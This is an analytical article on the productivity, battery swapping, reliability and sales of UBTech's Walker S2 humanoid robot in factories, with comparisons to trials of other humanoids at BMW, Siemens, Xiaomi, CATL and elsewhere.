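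A modern computer can analyse an image in a fraction of a second, so the slow part is probably getting the camera into position. Fixed cameras, which factories have used for decades, avoid that delay. The humanoid makes more sense where the checks are scattered around a car or change from model to model. Some checks also need hands, such as pulling a seat belt to show that it locks, and these bring back the problems of reaching and gripping.

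### Why only certain tasks suit the Walker S2

The Walker S2's hand has 11 joints. According to UBTech's 2025 results, it can push with 12.5 newtons at a fingertip, about the weight of 1.3 kg. Extra movement in the thumb lets the hand flatten out or pinch. The brochure gives a limit of 1 kg for a grasp with the fingers alone. A worm gear, a screw that turns a toothed wheel, drives the fingers. Such gears are strong for their size and often hold their position without power, which helps when carrying a box. But they tend to be slow, and a push on the fingertip doesn't easily travel back to the motor, so the hand depends more on its touch sensors to detect contact.

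A person still has to switch the end effector between tasks, as Tam acknowledged, perhaps because a human-like hand does some jobs less well than a specialised tool. A broad pad or a pair of hooks holds a bin more securely than fingers do, and a screwdriver fixed to the wrist can't twist in the grip. Fu and colleagues likewise replaced Tiangong's dexterous hands with a tool designed for boxes.

The change need not take long. If it took ten minutes and happened twice a day, the robot would lose 20 minutes a day. The bigger problem is that a person has to do it, so the robot can't switch from stacking boxes to another job on its own. UBTech's fifth-generation hand, with 19 powered joints and touch and visual sensors, looks like a step towards the multifunctional hand that Tam hoped for in 2026. The Walker S3 has quick-release arms and end effectors, according to 快科技, which would make a change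 faster but wouldn't remove the need for it.

Precision would still be difficult with a better hand. If a standing robot tilts by half a degree at the ankles, a hand one metre above them moves by almost 9 mm. This makes no difference when the robot puts a box on a trolley with a few centimetres to spare. In a visual check the robot doesn't touch the part, and software can correct for some of the movement by measuring from the part's edges. But a screw has to meet its hole within a millimetre or so and at nearly the right angle, or it will jam or damage the thread. The robot has to approach slowly, feel for the hole and correct itself while its body moves, whereas a bolted arm has a base that stays still.

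Cables add another problem because they bend. A bin keeps its shape, so the robot can find it and plan a grip from one 3D model, whereas a cable lies differently each time, moves when touched, and is hidden by the robot's fingers as the plug reaches the socket. People finish the job by feel and listen for the click. Mistakes with cables are also harder to spot. A single picture usually shows whether the robot has moved a box correctly, and if it hasn't, somebody can pick the box up and try again. A plug that is only half in may look fine, and the fault may not be noticed until the car has left the factory.

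UBTech lists harder jobs among the Walker S line's abilities, including tightening screws on car doors with an electric screwdriver and sticking on badges. The Walker S2 also plugs in and removes charging guns, though these are large, rigid connectors designed to align as they are inserted. So the robot is probably limited more by speed and reliability than by which tasks it can do at all. UBTech's laboratory success rate for loading and unloading machines also suggests this. A robot that succeeds three times out of four can perform the task in a video, but on a production line someone would have to stand beside it.

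## How many hours the robot can work: batteries, failures and repairs

A Walker S2 that is 40 per cent as productive as a person needs 20 hours to match an eight-hour shift. UBTECH's product page advertises "24/7 Continuous Operation", which would be more than enough, and the claim depends on the robot's ability to change its own battery. But empty batteries are a small part of the problem, because robots also drop things and break down.

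### How the robot changes its battery

The robot carries two 48-volt lithium batteries, so one can power it while it replaces the other, according to heise online's *Working 24/7*. Without the second battery, the robot could fall during the swap. In the manual for another two-legged Walker, UBTECH warns that the robot can fall if a low battery shuts it down.

Robotics & Automation News (2025) and UBTech's product page between them describe the swap:

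1. Software monitors the charge and decides, depending on how urgent the work is, whether to swap the battery or plug in and recharge. According to 叶, the robot heads for the nearest station when the charge falls below 20 per cent.
2. The robot switches to single-battery mode, in which the other battery carries the whole load.
3. Using both arms, it pulls out the used battery and puts it into a charging slot at the station.
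4. It installs a charged battery and goes back to work while the station recharges the old one.

The battery compartment is standardised, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robot Walker S2 launches autonomous battery swapping* (2025). The robot therefore handles the same object in the same place every time, which makes a swap easier than much of its factory work. UBTech says a swap takes less than three minutes but doesn't say whether this includes the walk to the station.

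### Running time and the share of the day lost

UBTECH's *Walker S2 Product Manual* gives a "comprehensive range" of 2.5 hours, but doesn't specify the load or whether the figure is for one battery or both. Robotics & Automation News reports about two hours of walking or four of standing, but it gives the robot's height as 160 cm and its weight as 43 kg. The Walker S2 is taller and much heavier, so the running times may be for a different robot.

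The uncertainty about the 2.5 hours turns out to matter little:

| Assumption | Work between swaps | Time per swap | Time lost in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours per battery, run until empty | 150 minutes | 3 minutes | 28 minutes (2.0%) |
| 2.5 hours per battery, swapped at 20% charge | 120 minutes | 3 minutes | 35 minutes (2.4%) |
| 2.5 hours for both batteries, each swapped at 20% | 60 minutes | 3 minutes | 69 minutes (4.8%) |
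| The same, plus a minute's walk each way | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 111 minutes (7.7%) |

Even in the worst of these cases, the robot has more than 22 hours a day left for work. Shortening the swap further would gain little. UBTECH reported in its 2026 interim results that its next industrial humanoid needs two minutes for a swap, which would save about 12 minutes a day under the second set of assumptions.

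Swapping batteries is an advantage over charging by cable. The manual lists the charger's output as 54 volts and 8 amps, or 432 watts, but doesn't give the batteries' capacity, so the charging time is unknown. If charging took as long as running, a robot charged by cable would work for half the day.

The battery station could also limit a large fleet. If 20 robots shared one station that serves a single robot at a time, they would occupy it for nearly 12 hours a day on the second set of assumptions and nearly 23 on the third, with robots queuing for much of that time. The factory would need more stations and more spare batteries.

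Batteries also wear out. UBTech doesn't appear to have published a lifespan for the Walker S2's batteries, but Gasgoo's *UBTECH Unveils New-Generation Walker S3, Edge Computing Power Reaches 2,070 TOPS* (2026) reports 3,000 charging cycles for its successor, which runs for up to eight hours per charge. If the S2's batteries also last 3,000 cycles, and a robot that swaps batteries 12 times a day rotates among three, each battery goes through four cycles a day and lasts about two years.

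### What a 99 per cent success rate means over a shift

In August 2026 Jiao Jichao, UBTech's head of research, told 机器之心 that success rates can exceed 99 per cent, and even reach 99.5, if the robots are resistant enough to disturbances. A disturbance could be a crooked box or a change in the light. Jiao was describing what is possible under a condition, and the industrial robots that UBTech was exhibiting at the time were wheeled Cruzr models. His figures are therefore not a measurement of the Walker S2. (The 99.5 per cent in UBTECH's 2025 results is for locating objects, not for completing tasks.)

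A robot that succeeds in 99 per cent of its cycles will still fail regularly, because it repeats its task so often. At 60 cycles an hour, it attempts 480 cycles in eight hours and fails about five times.

| Success rate | Failures in eight hours | Average time between failures | Chance of a shift without any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 120 | 4 minutes | Practically zero |
| 99% | 4.8 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0.8% |
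| 99.5% | 2.4 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 62% |

The 75 per cent is UBTech's laboratory result for loading and unloading, and the 99.9 per cent is roughly what IIoT World reports for the G2, a robot from the Chinese maker AgiBot. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent removes nine out of ten failures.

The last column assumes that failures are independent. Real failures probably cluster, since a batch of damaged boxes can cause several in a row. Shifts without a failure would then be more common than the table suggests, and shifts with failures would have more of them.

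### Who deals with a failure

If a box slips and the robot picks it up again without help, it might lose a minute, so five such failures would take up about 1 per cent of the shift. If the robot has to wait for a person, each stop might last ten minutes. At 99 per cent success, it would then lose 48 minutes, a tenth of the shift, and the person could lose as much time.

This is why it matters whether Jiao counts a dropped box that the robot picks up again as a success. If he does, every remaining failure needs a person. If he counts it as a failure, people may have to step in much less often than the table suggests. 机器之心 doesn't report which he meant.

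UBTech has made some progress on recovery. According to its interim results, the robots can now deal with a badly tilted container on their own. The company gives no figure for how often this works.

UBTECH's manual tells people to stay at least 1.5 metres from a Walker S2 while it is operating, so they have to stop the robot before they can reach a box or anything else at its feet. When an operator interrupts a task by remote control, the task goes back to its first step, although the operator can skip forward again.

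A fault in the force sensors takes more work. Someone has to hoist the robot on a stand until its feet are off the floor, press the emergency stop and restart it ten seconds later. The robot takes about a minute to start up, and then a person has to hold it steady while lowering it to the ground. The whole procedure may take only a few minutes.

Ten robots at 99 per cent success have 48 failures a shift. At ten minutes each, these take up 480 minutes, or one person's entire eight hours. If each robot is 40 per cent as productive as a worker, the ten of them do the work of four people but need a fifth person to deal with the failures. At 99.5 per cent success, that person could look after 20 robots.

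A remote operator could considerably reduce the time people spend helping the robots. Using a robot's cameras and controlling its arms, the operator might sort out a jammed box in two minutes without walking anywhere, and the ten robots would then need only 96 minutes of help per shift. According to its interim results, UBTech has tested remote control between regions over wireless links and set up regular test points for it at its data collection centre. The results mention remote control as a way to operate robots at a distance, try out solutions for customers and collect training data, but they don't mention using it to help robots that get stuck in customers' factories. UBTech doesn't appear to have published how many robots one person supervises, which a buyer would need to know to calculate the savings.

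### Repairs and wear

Restarting a robot doesn't fix a broken part. Makers of conventional industrial robots claim an average of 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, according to Sickler's *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (2019). The lower figure is more than four and a half years of non-stop work. Both figures cover only breakdowns of the machine, not errors such as dropped boxes. Sickler adds that the equipment around a robot may still be less reliable than its users want.

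No comparable figure seems to exist for the Walker S2, but it has many more parts that can fail. A typical industrial arm has six joints, while the Walker S2 has 52 degrees of freedom. If each were as reliable as a joint in an arm that averages 40,000 hours between breakdowns, and any one failure stopped the robot, it would break down about every 4,600 hours on average, or every six months of continuous work. The real figure is probably lower, because manufacturers have had decades to improve conventional arms and the calculation leaves out the cameras, computers and batteries.

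The effect on working hours depends just as much on how long a repair takes:

Share of time available = time between breakdowns ÷ (time between breakdowns + repair time)

If a robot breaks down every 500 hours, or about once every three weeks of continuous work, and waits two days for an engineer each time, it is available 91 per cent of the time. If someone on site can fix it in four hours, that rises to more than 99 per cent. UBTech allows only engineers it has certified to service the robot, so the hours it can work could depend more on how far away the nearest one is than on how good its joints are.

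The manual also requires the factory's own staff to look for cracks in the joints, tighten loose screws, listen for scraping in the cooling fan and inspect the battery compartment for deformation. The compartment is worth checking because 12 swaps a day add up to more than 4,000 a year.

The legs and hands wear much faster than that. A robot that squats for one box a minute, 22 hours a day, makes 1,320 squats a day and nearly half a million a year, and its hands grip just as often. The American maker Figure puts each new robot through thousands of squats, shoulder presses and jogging sessions before delivery, according to eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone*. This catches early defects, but a few thousand squats are a few days' work at that rate, so the testing reveals little about wear after a year. UBTech doesn't appear to have published a service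 life for the Walker S2's joints or hands.

Some stoppages start outside the robot. Agility Robotics, another American maker, runs its fleet software on remote servers. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*, by the company's engineers Corpuz and Bogle (2026), describes their work to make this setup more reliable. The Walker S2 also depends on a network, and UBTech's manual requires a delay of at most 100 milliseconds and the loss of no more than 1 per cent of data packets.

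### Working through the night

When UBTech announced the battery swap in July 2025, EyeShenzhen's *Walker S2 swaps its own battery without powering down* (2025) reported that it would let the robot operate around the clock. *UBTECH Robotics' Walker S2 humanoid robot offers autonomous battery swap capabilities* (Culverhouse, 2025) attributed the same claim to the company. Neither reported that a robot had worked for 24 hours, and UBTech doesn't appear to have published a log of a Walker S2's hours at a customer's site, so an estimate has to rely on the assumptions above.

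With staff present day and night, battery swaps leave the robot about 23.4 working hours a day. If it succeeds 99 per cent of the time and each failure takes up ten minutes, that falls to 21.3 hours, and a two-day repair after every 500 hours reduces it to an average of about 19. At 40 per cent of a person's hourly output, the robot would produce almost as much in a day as one worker does in a shift.

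The result is much worse if everyone goes home after the day shift. The robot works until the first failure it can't fix itself, then stands still until morning. On average, this failure comes after 1 hour 40 minutes at 99 per cent success, or 3 hours 20 minutes at 99.5 per cent. Even without breakdowns, the robot works for 9 to 11 hours, including the day shift, and produces about half as much as a worker.

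A factory that wants the longer hours therefore has to pay someone to be there at night or to watch remotely. It also has to leave the lights on, because the Walker S2 navigates by camera and needs at least 200 lux.

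## How other humanoids in factories compare

Several other companies have published results from humanoids in factories, but rarely as a percentage of human productivity, the measure Tam used. They usually publish a cycle time, a throughput or a success rate, without the time a person needs for the same job. The next best baseline is the pace of the production line, since the people working on it must at least keep up.

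This baseline flatters the robot whenever a worker could do the job faster than the line requires.

### Carrying and loading parts

The longest trial with usable numbers took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes how the company's two-legged Figure 02 spent 11 months there, eventually working ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. In each cycle it took three sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them to within 5 mm on a fixture, where conventional robot arms then welded them.

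Figure AI set three requirements. A cycle should take 84 seconds, including 37 for loading. The robot should place all three parts correctly in more than 99 per cent of cycles, and nobody should have to pause or reset it during a shift. The company doesn't say whether the robot met any of these, but its totals are enough to estimate the average cycle. The robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours:

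90,000 parts ÷ 3 parts per cycle = 30,000 cycles

1,250 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 30,000 cycles = 150 seconds per cycle

84 seconds ÷ 150 seconds = 56 per cent of the required pace

The robot may have been faster than this while it was working, because the 1,250 hours could include time when the line had stopped. But 56 per cent may overstate its speed at loading. The required cycle allows 37 seconds for loading and 47 seconds for everything else, presumably mostly welding. If everything else always took 47 seconds, loading took the other 103 seconds of the average cycle, so the robot loaded at 36 per cent of the required speed.

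Walking doesn't explain much of the 150 seconds. Figure AI estimates that the robot took more than 1.2 million steps and covered more than 200 miles, which works out at about 40 steps and 11 metres per cycle. A person walks that far in about ten seconds.

Figure AI's account warrants some caution. Fortune (2025) investigated the partnership that April and found "a far more modest affair" than the company's videos and its chief executive, Brett Adcock, had suggested. The customer, BMW Group, gives at least some support to the later totals. It also credits the robot with helping to produce more than 30,000 cars, though over ten months, and gives no cycle time.

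BMW has since begun using the newer Figure 03 to move components from containers into trolleys. In August 2026 Ulrich Wieland, the plant's head of logistics, told the New York Times that the robots were "still slower than humans" but that development was moving quickly, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Wieland gave no percentage, but as the customer he has less reason than the manufacturer to overstate the robot's performance.

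A trial in Germany used a task closer to the Walker S2's box stacking. The British company Humanoid (2026) sent its HMND 01, a humanoid on wheels, to a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen for two weeks. The robot took totes (plastic carrying bins) from a stack, carried them to a conveyor and put them down for human workers. It moved 60 totes an hour, ran for more than eight hours and succeeded in more than 90 per cent of attempts. Siemens (2026) published the same results, so here the customer also confirms the speed.

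Sixty totes an hour is one a minute. Neither company says how long a person takes:

| If a person needs | The robot's hourly ratio is |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 33% |
| 30 seconds | 50% |
| 45 seconds | 75% |

A person who only lifts a tote and carries it a few steps would probably need 20 to 30 seconds, which would put the robot's productivity almost exactly in line with Tam's range. But this is a guess, and a longer walk to the conveyor would change the result. Sixty an hour was also the target the two companies had agreed on. They may have chosen it to suit the people at the conveyor, in which case the robot could perhaps have gone faster.

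The companies report separate success rates for all picks and placements and for autonomous ones, which suggests that people helped with some. The target for continuous work without help was only 30 minutes. At a success rate of exactly 90 per cent, the robot would have about a 4 per cent chance of moving 30 totes in a row without a failure. So it either did much better than 90 per cent during those half-hours or recovered from some failures on its own.

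The HMND 01 can use a humanoid hand with 12 degrees of freedom, but at Siemens it used a two-finger gripper, according to heise online's *Hannover Messe*. This fits Tam's admission that the Walker S2 needs different hands for different tasks.

### Keeping pace with a car line

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics and car company, has tested humanoids in its own car plant. ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026) reports a three-hour trial in which a robot installed self-tapping nuts on two sides at once. The robot met the required cycle time of 76 seconds and succeeded 90.2 per cent of the time. It worked independently, according to eWeek's *Xiaomi's New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory*.

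Four months later Xiaomi announced that the success rate had risen to 98 per cent, one percentage point below that of human workers, as TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports. The human rate is therefore about 99 per cent, which makes it possible to calculate a ratio for the first trial:

(76 ÷ 76) × (90.2 ÷ 99) = 91 per cent

This is far above Tam's range, but it holds only if a worker also needs the full 76 seconds. If the worker could install the nuts in half that time, the ratio would be 46 per cent.

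The number of robots matters just as much. Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, told CNBC that "the two humanoid robots are able to keep up with our pace", according to Supercar Blondie's *Xiaomi's humanoid robot has just completed complex EV assembly task in*. If both robots were needed for a job that one person does, each was again only 46 per cent as productive as that person. But they may have been doing different jobs, since TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* mentions moving materials as well as installing nuts.

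TechRepublic also reports that the robots completed about 90 per cent of the work assigned to them, while ChinaEVHome gives 90.2 per cent as the success rate for the nuts. These measures can differ, because a robot that made no mistakes could still leave a tenth of its work undone if it ran out of time.

At one cycle every 76 seconds, a robot attempts 142 installations in three hours. With a success rate of 90.2 per cent, about 14 of them fail, or one every 13 minutes. At 98 per cent, one fails every 63 minutes, a large improvement in four months. A human worker with a 99 per cent success rate fails about once every two hours, half as often as the robot at 98 per cent.

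The ratio for July would be 99 per cent if the robot still met the 76-second cycle, but Xiaomi didn't say whether it did, and a robot can raise its success rate by slowing down. Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* points out that the company also left out the robot's uptime, how much of the work was autonomous, and the number of parts it handled.

Xiaomi gave the robots two more jobs, sorting side panels for the car's centre console and folding parts bins for reuse. Both had a success rate of 90 per cent, about the same as the initial rate for nut installation. TechNode describes the panel sorting as the first long continuous job with flexible parts that a humanoid has done in a car factory.

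Xiaomi's Lu compared the robots to interns and said that they weren't doing "an official job" on the line. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that Xiaomi still regards cycle time and yield, the share of output that is good, as the main obstacles to wider use. These two quantities determine the hourly productivity ratio.

### Robots that work about as fast as people

In May 2026 Figure AI held a ten-hour contest between its Figure 03 robots and an intern named Aime. Each side had to find the barcode on a package, pick the package up and put it on a conveyor with the barcode facing down. Aime sorted 12,924 packages and the robots 12,732, according to ProPakistani's *Human intern beats humanoid robot at its own game* (2026). The robots' output was therefore 98.5 per cent of his.

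The robots compared less well with Aime per working hour, because he took breaks. ProPakistani gives his average as 2.79 seconds per package, which is the full ten hours, including breaks, divided by 12,924 packages. If his breaks added up to an hour, he averaged 2.51 seconds per package while working, and the robots were 89 per cent as productive as he was per working hour.

Aime may not have been a typical worker either. As an intern, he might be slower than an experienced sorter, but he was also racing. ForkLog's *Figure AI's robots defeated by human in parcel sorting contest* (2026) mentions that he ended the shift with a sore left forearm. A time study would use a pace that a worker can keep up every day, and the robots might have beaten that pace.

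The robots kept up their speed for much longer than a shift. In a 200-hour run, three of them took turns at the conveyor and processed 249,560 packages, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. That is 2.89 seconds per package, 2 per cent slower than in the contest. When one robot's battery ran low, after about four hours, another took its place. A factory would also need three people to staff the position around the clock.

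Adcock said there had been no failures during the 200 hours. But heise online reports that robots dropped packages or placed them badly, and a critic quoted in Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* noticed some with the barcode facing the wrong way. If the contest total of 12,732 includes such packages, the robots sorted fewer than that correctly. The critic also objected that the robots' task was only a small part of sorting at a real logistics centre.

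The battery maker CATL claims human speed for Xiaomo, a humanoid that connects high-voltage test plugs to finished battery packs at the company's plant in Luoyang, in central China. Assembly Magazine reports that the robot succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time, with cycle times comparable to those of skilled workers, and handles nearly three times as much work a day.

The cycle times imply that the robot's hourly output is about 100 per cent of a person's. The threefold daily workload is consistent with that if CATL compared nearly 24 hours of the robot's work with one person's eight-hour shift.

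Xiaomo's speed is surprising because plugging in cables is hard for robots. One explanation may be that people are also slow at it. Yicai Global's *China's CATL Deploys Embodied Intelligent Robots at Luoyang Battery Plant* mentions a risk of high-voltage arcing when workers plug in the cables by hand, so they may have to be careful. CATL also has an interest in the result, since its founder backs Spirit AI, the startup that developed the robot. Neither article gives the cycle time in seconds or how often people have to help.

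AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, has published more numbers than CATL, but none for people doing the same work. Its wheeled humanoid, the G2, loads tablets into testing machines and unloads them at a factory of the electronics manufacturer Longcheer in Nanchang. AGIBOT (2026) reports 19 to 20 seconds per operation, up to 310 tablets an hour and a success rate above 99.9 per cent.

The figures of 19.5 seconds per operation and 310 tablets an hour can't both describe one robot handling one tablet at a time. At 19.5 seconds per operation, it would handle about 185 tablets an hour, so reaching 310 would require either more than one robot or two tablets per operation. The company's figure of about 3,000 tablets per shift is also hard to reconcile with one robot, which would need about 16 hours at 185 an hour.

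The success rate is more useful. At 185 operations an hour, a robot that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time fails about once every five and a half hours. AGIBOT also reports downtime below 4 per cent over 140 hours of operation and describes human intervention as minimal, but gives no count.

China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes a later run at the same factory, in which eight robots worked around the clock from 23 to 28 June. The newspaper calls this "prototype validation", although AgiBot had announced a mass-production deployment in April and planned to have 100 robots in place by the end of September. It also reports that the robots separated good products from faulty ones with a 100 per cent success rate, though presumably the testing machine finds the faults and the robot only puts each tablet in the right place.

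### Robots without a published work rate

Digit, Agility Robotics' two-legged robot, has been moving totes at a warehouse of the logistics company GXO in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* reports the total. One robot moving a tote every minute would take about 208 eight-hour shifts to move 100,000, while one moving a tote every three minutes would take 625. Calculating Digit's speed from the total would require the number of robots and the hours they worked.

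At a Schaeffler car parts factory in South Carolina, Digit takes about a minute to carry an 11 kg basket from a stamping press to a conveyor. Calculating its productivity relative to a person's would also require the time for the return trip and the time a person needs. Digit can't yet detect people nearby, so it works behind a plexiglass barrier and doesn't have to slow down for them.

According to IIoT World, Tesla has confirmed that its Optimus robot sorts battery cells and handles parts, but has not published throughput or error rates. Carscoops reports that Hyundai, which owns Atlas maker Boston Dynamics, plans to have its robots organise parts for assembly workers. Hyundai doesn't appear to have published a work rate for Atlas.

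Because of these gaps, the published results probably overstate how well humanoids perform in general. A company has good reason to announce that its robot reaches 98 per cent of human output, but if the figure is 25 per cent, it can report how many boxes the robot has moved instead. Companies that do publish productivity figures tend to choose their robot's best task. In Reuters' *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), half a dozen executives and researchers said that Chinese humanoids still lack the intelligence for general-purpose work. Tang Wenbin, who runs the robotics company Yuanli Lingji, told an industry panel in March that "a lot of what we see is dancing disguised as working".

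### Is 30 to 50 per cent typical?

The table leaves out Digit, Optimus and Atlas. The ratios are estimates, and those for BMW and Xiaomi use the pace of the production line as the baseline.

| Robot and site | Length of trial | Success rate | Human help | Hourly productivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW | More than 1,250 hours | Only a target (above 99%) | Only a target (none) | 36 to 56% |
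| HMND 01 at Siemens | Two weeks | Above 90% | None for at least 30 minutes at a time | 33 to 50% if a person needs 20 to 30 seconds |
| Xiaomi's robot in its car plant | Three hours | 90.2%, later 98% | None reported | 91%, or 46% if two robots replace one worker |
| Figure 03 in the sorting contest | Ten hours | Not stated | Not stated | 89% with an hour of human breaks |
| Xiaomo at CATL | Not stated | Above 99% | Not stated | About 100% |
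| AgiBot G2 at Longcheer | 140 hours | Above 99.9% | "Minimal" | Unknown |

The two lowest results come from jobs in which the robot fetches something, carries it and puts it down somewhere else. The Walker S2 does the same when it stacks boxes, so Tam's 30 to 50 per cent looks typical for this kind of work. Wieland's remark about the robots at BMW fits this range, but it would also be true of a robot at 90 per cent of human productivity.

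In the jobs where robots come close to human speed, the work comes to them or stays within reach. A robot at a conveyor or a test station doesn't have to find its way, stop in the right place or balance a load while it turns. The objects also arrive in roughly the same position each time.

Legs alone don't seem to make the difference. Figure 03 has legs and nearly matched a person at sorting packages, while the HMND 01 has wheels and still needed a minute per tote. Wheels may help a robot carry things, but it still has to approach the stack, locate the next tote and grip it. (Sterling Anderson, GM's product chief, has questioned whether factory robots need legs at all, according to Carscoops.)

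The 30 to 50 per cent figure is harder to judge for quality control, the other task Tam named, because none of these robots inspects car badges or lamps as UBTech's do. The nearest comparisons are the test stations at CATL and Longcheer, where robots connect or load a product and a machine does the testing. The range seems low if the Walker S2 stands at one station and checks parts as they arrive, but more reasonable if it has to walk around a car and steady its camera at each point.

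Tam's estimate also dates from January 2026, before the Xiaomi trial, AgiBot's published results and the sorting contest. Xiaomi cut its failure rate from nearly 10 per cent to 2 per cent in four months. A range that was typical in January could have been low by the end of the year, at least for work at a fixed station.

Humanoids also face the most competition from bolted-down robot arms at fixed stations. Ben Armstrong, who runs the Industrial Performance Center at MIT, told the New York Times that simpler automation could do many repetitive factory jobs more cheaply than humanoids. The Walker S2's supporters value it because it can move between workplaces, but in the trials that required robots to move around, the robots seem to have been at most about half as productive as people.

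## Why factories order a robot that works at half speed

UBTech sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 and earned 820.6 million yuan from them and related services. According to its interim results, it sold another 921 in the first half of 2026, about 20 times as many as in the same months of 2025, and earned another 590.3 million yuan.

Almost all of this growth came in the second half of 2025. The interim results imply that UBTech sold 45 full-size humanoids in the first half and 1,034 in the second. In the next six months it sold 921, or 11 per cent fewer, and revenue fell by a quarter, from 782 million yuan to 590 million. The decline may not reflect weaker demand, because UBTech delivers many of its robots late in the year. At least two of its large contracts in 2025 called for delivery by December.

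### How many robots went to factories

UBTech told the Financial Times in January 2026 that it had met its target of delivering 500 factory humanoids in 2025. This is less than half of the 1,079, but both numbers can be right, because UBTech may have exceeded its target and the larger number covers full-size humanoids of every kind.

Some of the others went to universities and laboratories. SMM, a Chinese metals news service, reported that UBTech expected to deliver more than 300 robots for education and research in 2025, including the Tiangong Xingzhe, a 172 cm research model. Subtracting those 300 and the target of 500 Walker S2s leaves about 280 robots for all other uses, including any Walker S2s beyond the target.

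But UBTech's annual results describe production and delivery of the Walker S2 alone as "1,000-unit-level", which would mean that other models made up little of the total. UBTech therefore probably delivered between 500 and 1,000 Walker S2s in 2025. An outside estimate in China Electronics News (2026) puts the company's humanoid shipments for the year near the bottom of that range, at about 600 of the 14,400 shipped by all Chinese companies.

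Some delivered Walker S2s may be in data collection centres rather than factories. When UBTECH announced the start of mass delivery in November 2025, it listed these centres among the robot's industrial uses, alongside car plants, smart factories and logistics.

### What the largest orders were for

In a data collection centre, robots practise tasks such as stacking boxes, often under a person's remote control, and record their movements so that engineers can use the recordings to train AI models. The centre does not need the boxes stacked, so it can buy a slow robot without losing any output.

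UBTech's filings don't show how many robots go to such centres, because they divide revenue by sector. In 2025 education accounted for 7 per cent of full-size humanoid revenue and logistics for 6 per cent. The other 87 per cent came from "other sector-tailored" products, a category that could include sales to both car plants and data centres. In the first half of 2026 that category's share rose to 96 per cent, and logistics fell to zero.

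UBTech's announced contracts are more informative. TechNode's *UBTECH's Walker series humanoid robot orders exceed 630 million yuan in 2025* (2025) and KrASIA's *UBTech lands major contract* supply most of the missing values.

| Order in 2025 | Value (million yuan) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| September order, UBTech's largest until then | 250 | Not stated |
| Guangxi, October | 126 | Data collection and testing centre |
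| Zigong, November | 159 | Data collection centre |
| Fangchenggang, November | 264 | Data collection and testing centre, and an AI education project |
| All other orders | About 300 | Not itemised |
| Total by late November | 1,100 | |

The three contracts for data centres add up to 549 million yuan, half of the total. Production lines could therefore account for at most half of the orders by value, and only if the September order and all the smaller ones came from factories. The true share is probably lower. (The contracts can include other equipment, so the share of robots may differ from the share of money.)

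This supports what Marco Wang, a researcher at the market research firm Interact Analysis in Shanghai, told the Financial Times in January 2026. He said most humanoids deployed in China were in government-sponsored research centres, which "doesn't really mean anything about commercial operations". He added that many deployments elsewhere were still demonstrations or proofs of concept.

UBTech also took orders faster than it recorded revenue from them. It reported that no customer contributed more than 10 per cent of its 2025 revenue of about 2 billion yuan, or about 200 million. The September and Fangchenggang orders were each larger than that, so unless each came from several customers, UBTech can't have recorded either in full that year.

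### What factories are doing with them

In November 2025 UBTech named eight industrial partners, from carmakers such as BYD and Geely to the courier company SF Express. It said it "collaborates with" them, which could mean anything from a single trial to a regular order, and it gave no number of robots for any of them.

UBTech's descriptions of this work have become more modest. Its annual results say that humanoids had made the "official transition" from field trials to commercial application by the end of 2025. Its interim results for the next six months say that it carried out "solution validation" for handling materials, loading sheet metal, sorting parcels and stacking. Validation normally comes before regular use, so at least some of these jobs were still at the trial stage.

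UBTech also reports completed deliveries to Foxconn, Honda, the American electronics manufacturer Jabil and the French car parts supplier OPmobility. It mentions these customers when discussing wheeled humanoids for factory logistics, but it reported zero revenue from full-size humanoids in the logistics category in the same six months. Either the customers bought other machines, such as UBTech's driverless carts, or the company counted the humanoids in another category.

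The two best-known foreign buyers are also testing the robot. In January 2026 UBTech announced that Airbus had bought the Walker S2 for a joint effort to explore uses in aircraft manufacturing, according to Xinhua's *China's UBTECH expands overseas reach with Airbus robot deal* (2026). Airbus told the Financial Times that the collaboration was at "a very early concept testing phase" and that it was discussing possible collaborations with other companies. Neither company appears to have published how many robots Airbus bought.

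The American chipmaker Texas Instruments bought Walker S2s for its plants in 2025. MERICS points out that UBTech builds Texas Instruments components into its robots, so the purchase may be part of a reciprocal arrangement. Texas Instruments could also sell chips for other humanoids if they become common, which gives it a reason to buy a few robots even if they never save it any labour.

More recent foreign orders have less to do with factories. Gasgoo's *UBTECH Steps Up Overseas Push, Secures Over 50 Million Yuan* (2026) reports orders from Europe, Japan and South Korea that feature the Walker C1, a service robot, and the U1 companion robot.

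### Fear of falling behind

Tam gave the Financial Times a different explanation for the orders. He said manufacturers don't want to lose out to competitors. If Tesla put its own humanoids on the production line, he said, "that means maybe BYD, they are staying behind."

This is a reasonable motive for a small order. UBTech's average revenue per humanoid in early 2026 was about 640,000 yuan. At that price, ten robots cost 6.4 million yuan, which a large carmaker can easily afford. Its engineers find out which jobs suit a humanoid, how to lay out a workstation for it and how often it fails. The carmaker has a head start if the robots improve quickly, and has lost very little if they don't.

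A factory can learn most of what it needs from ten slow robots, so the wish to learn doesn't justify buying a thousand. A factory that buys many early will also own outdated robots when a better model arrives. UBTech unveiled the Walker S3 only 16 months after it introduced the S2.

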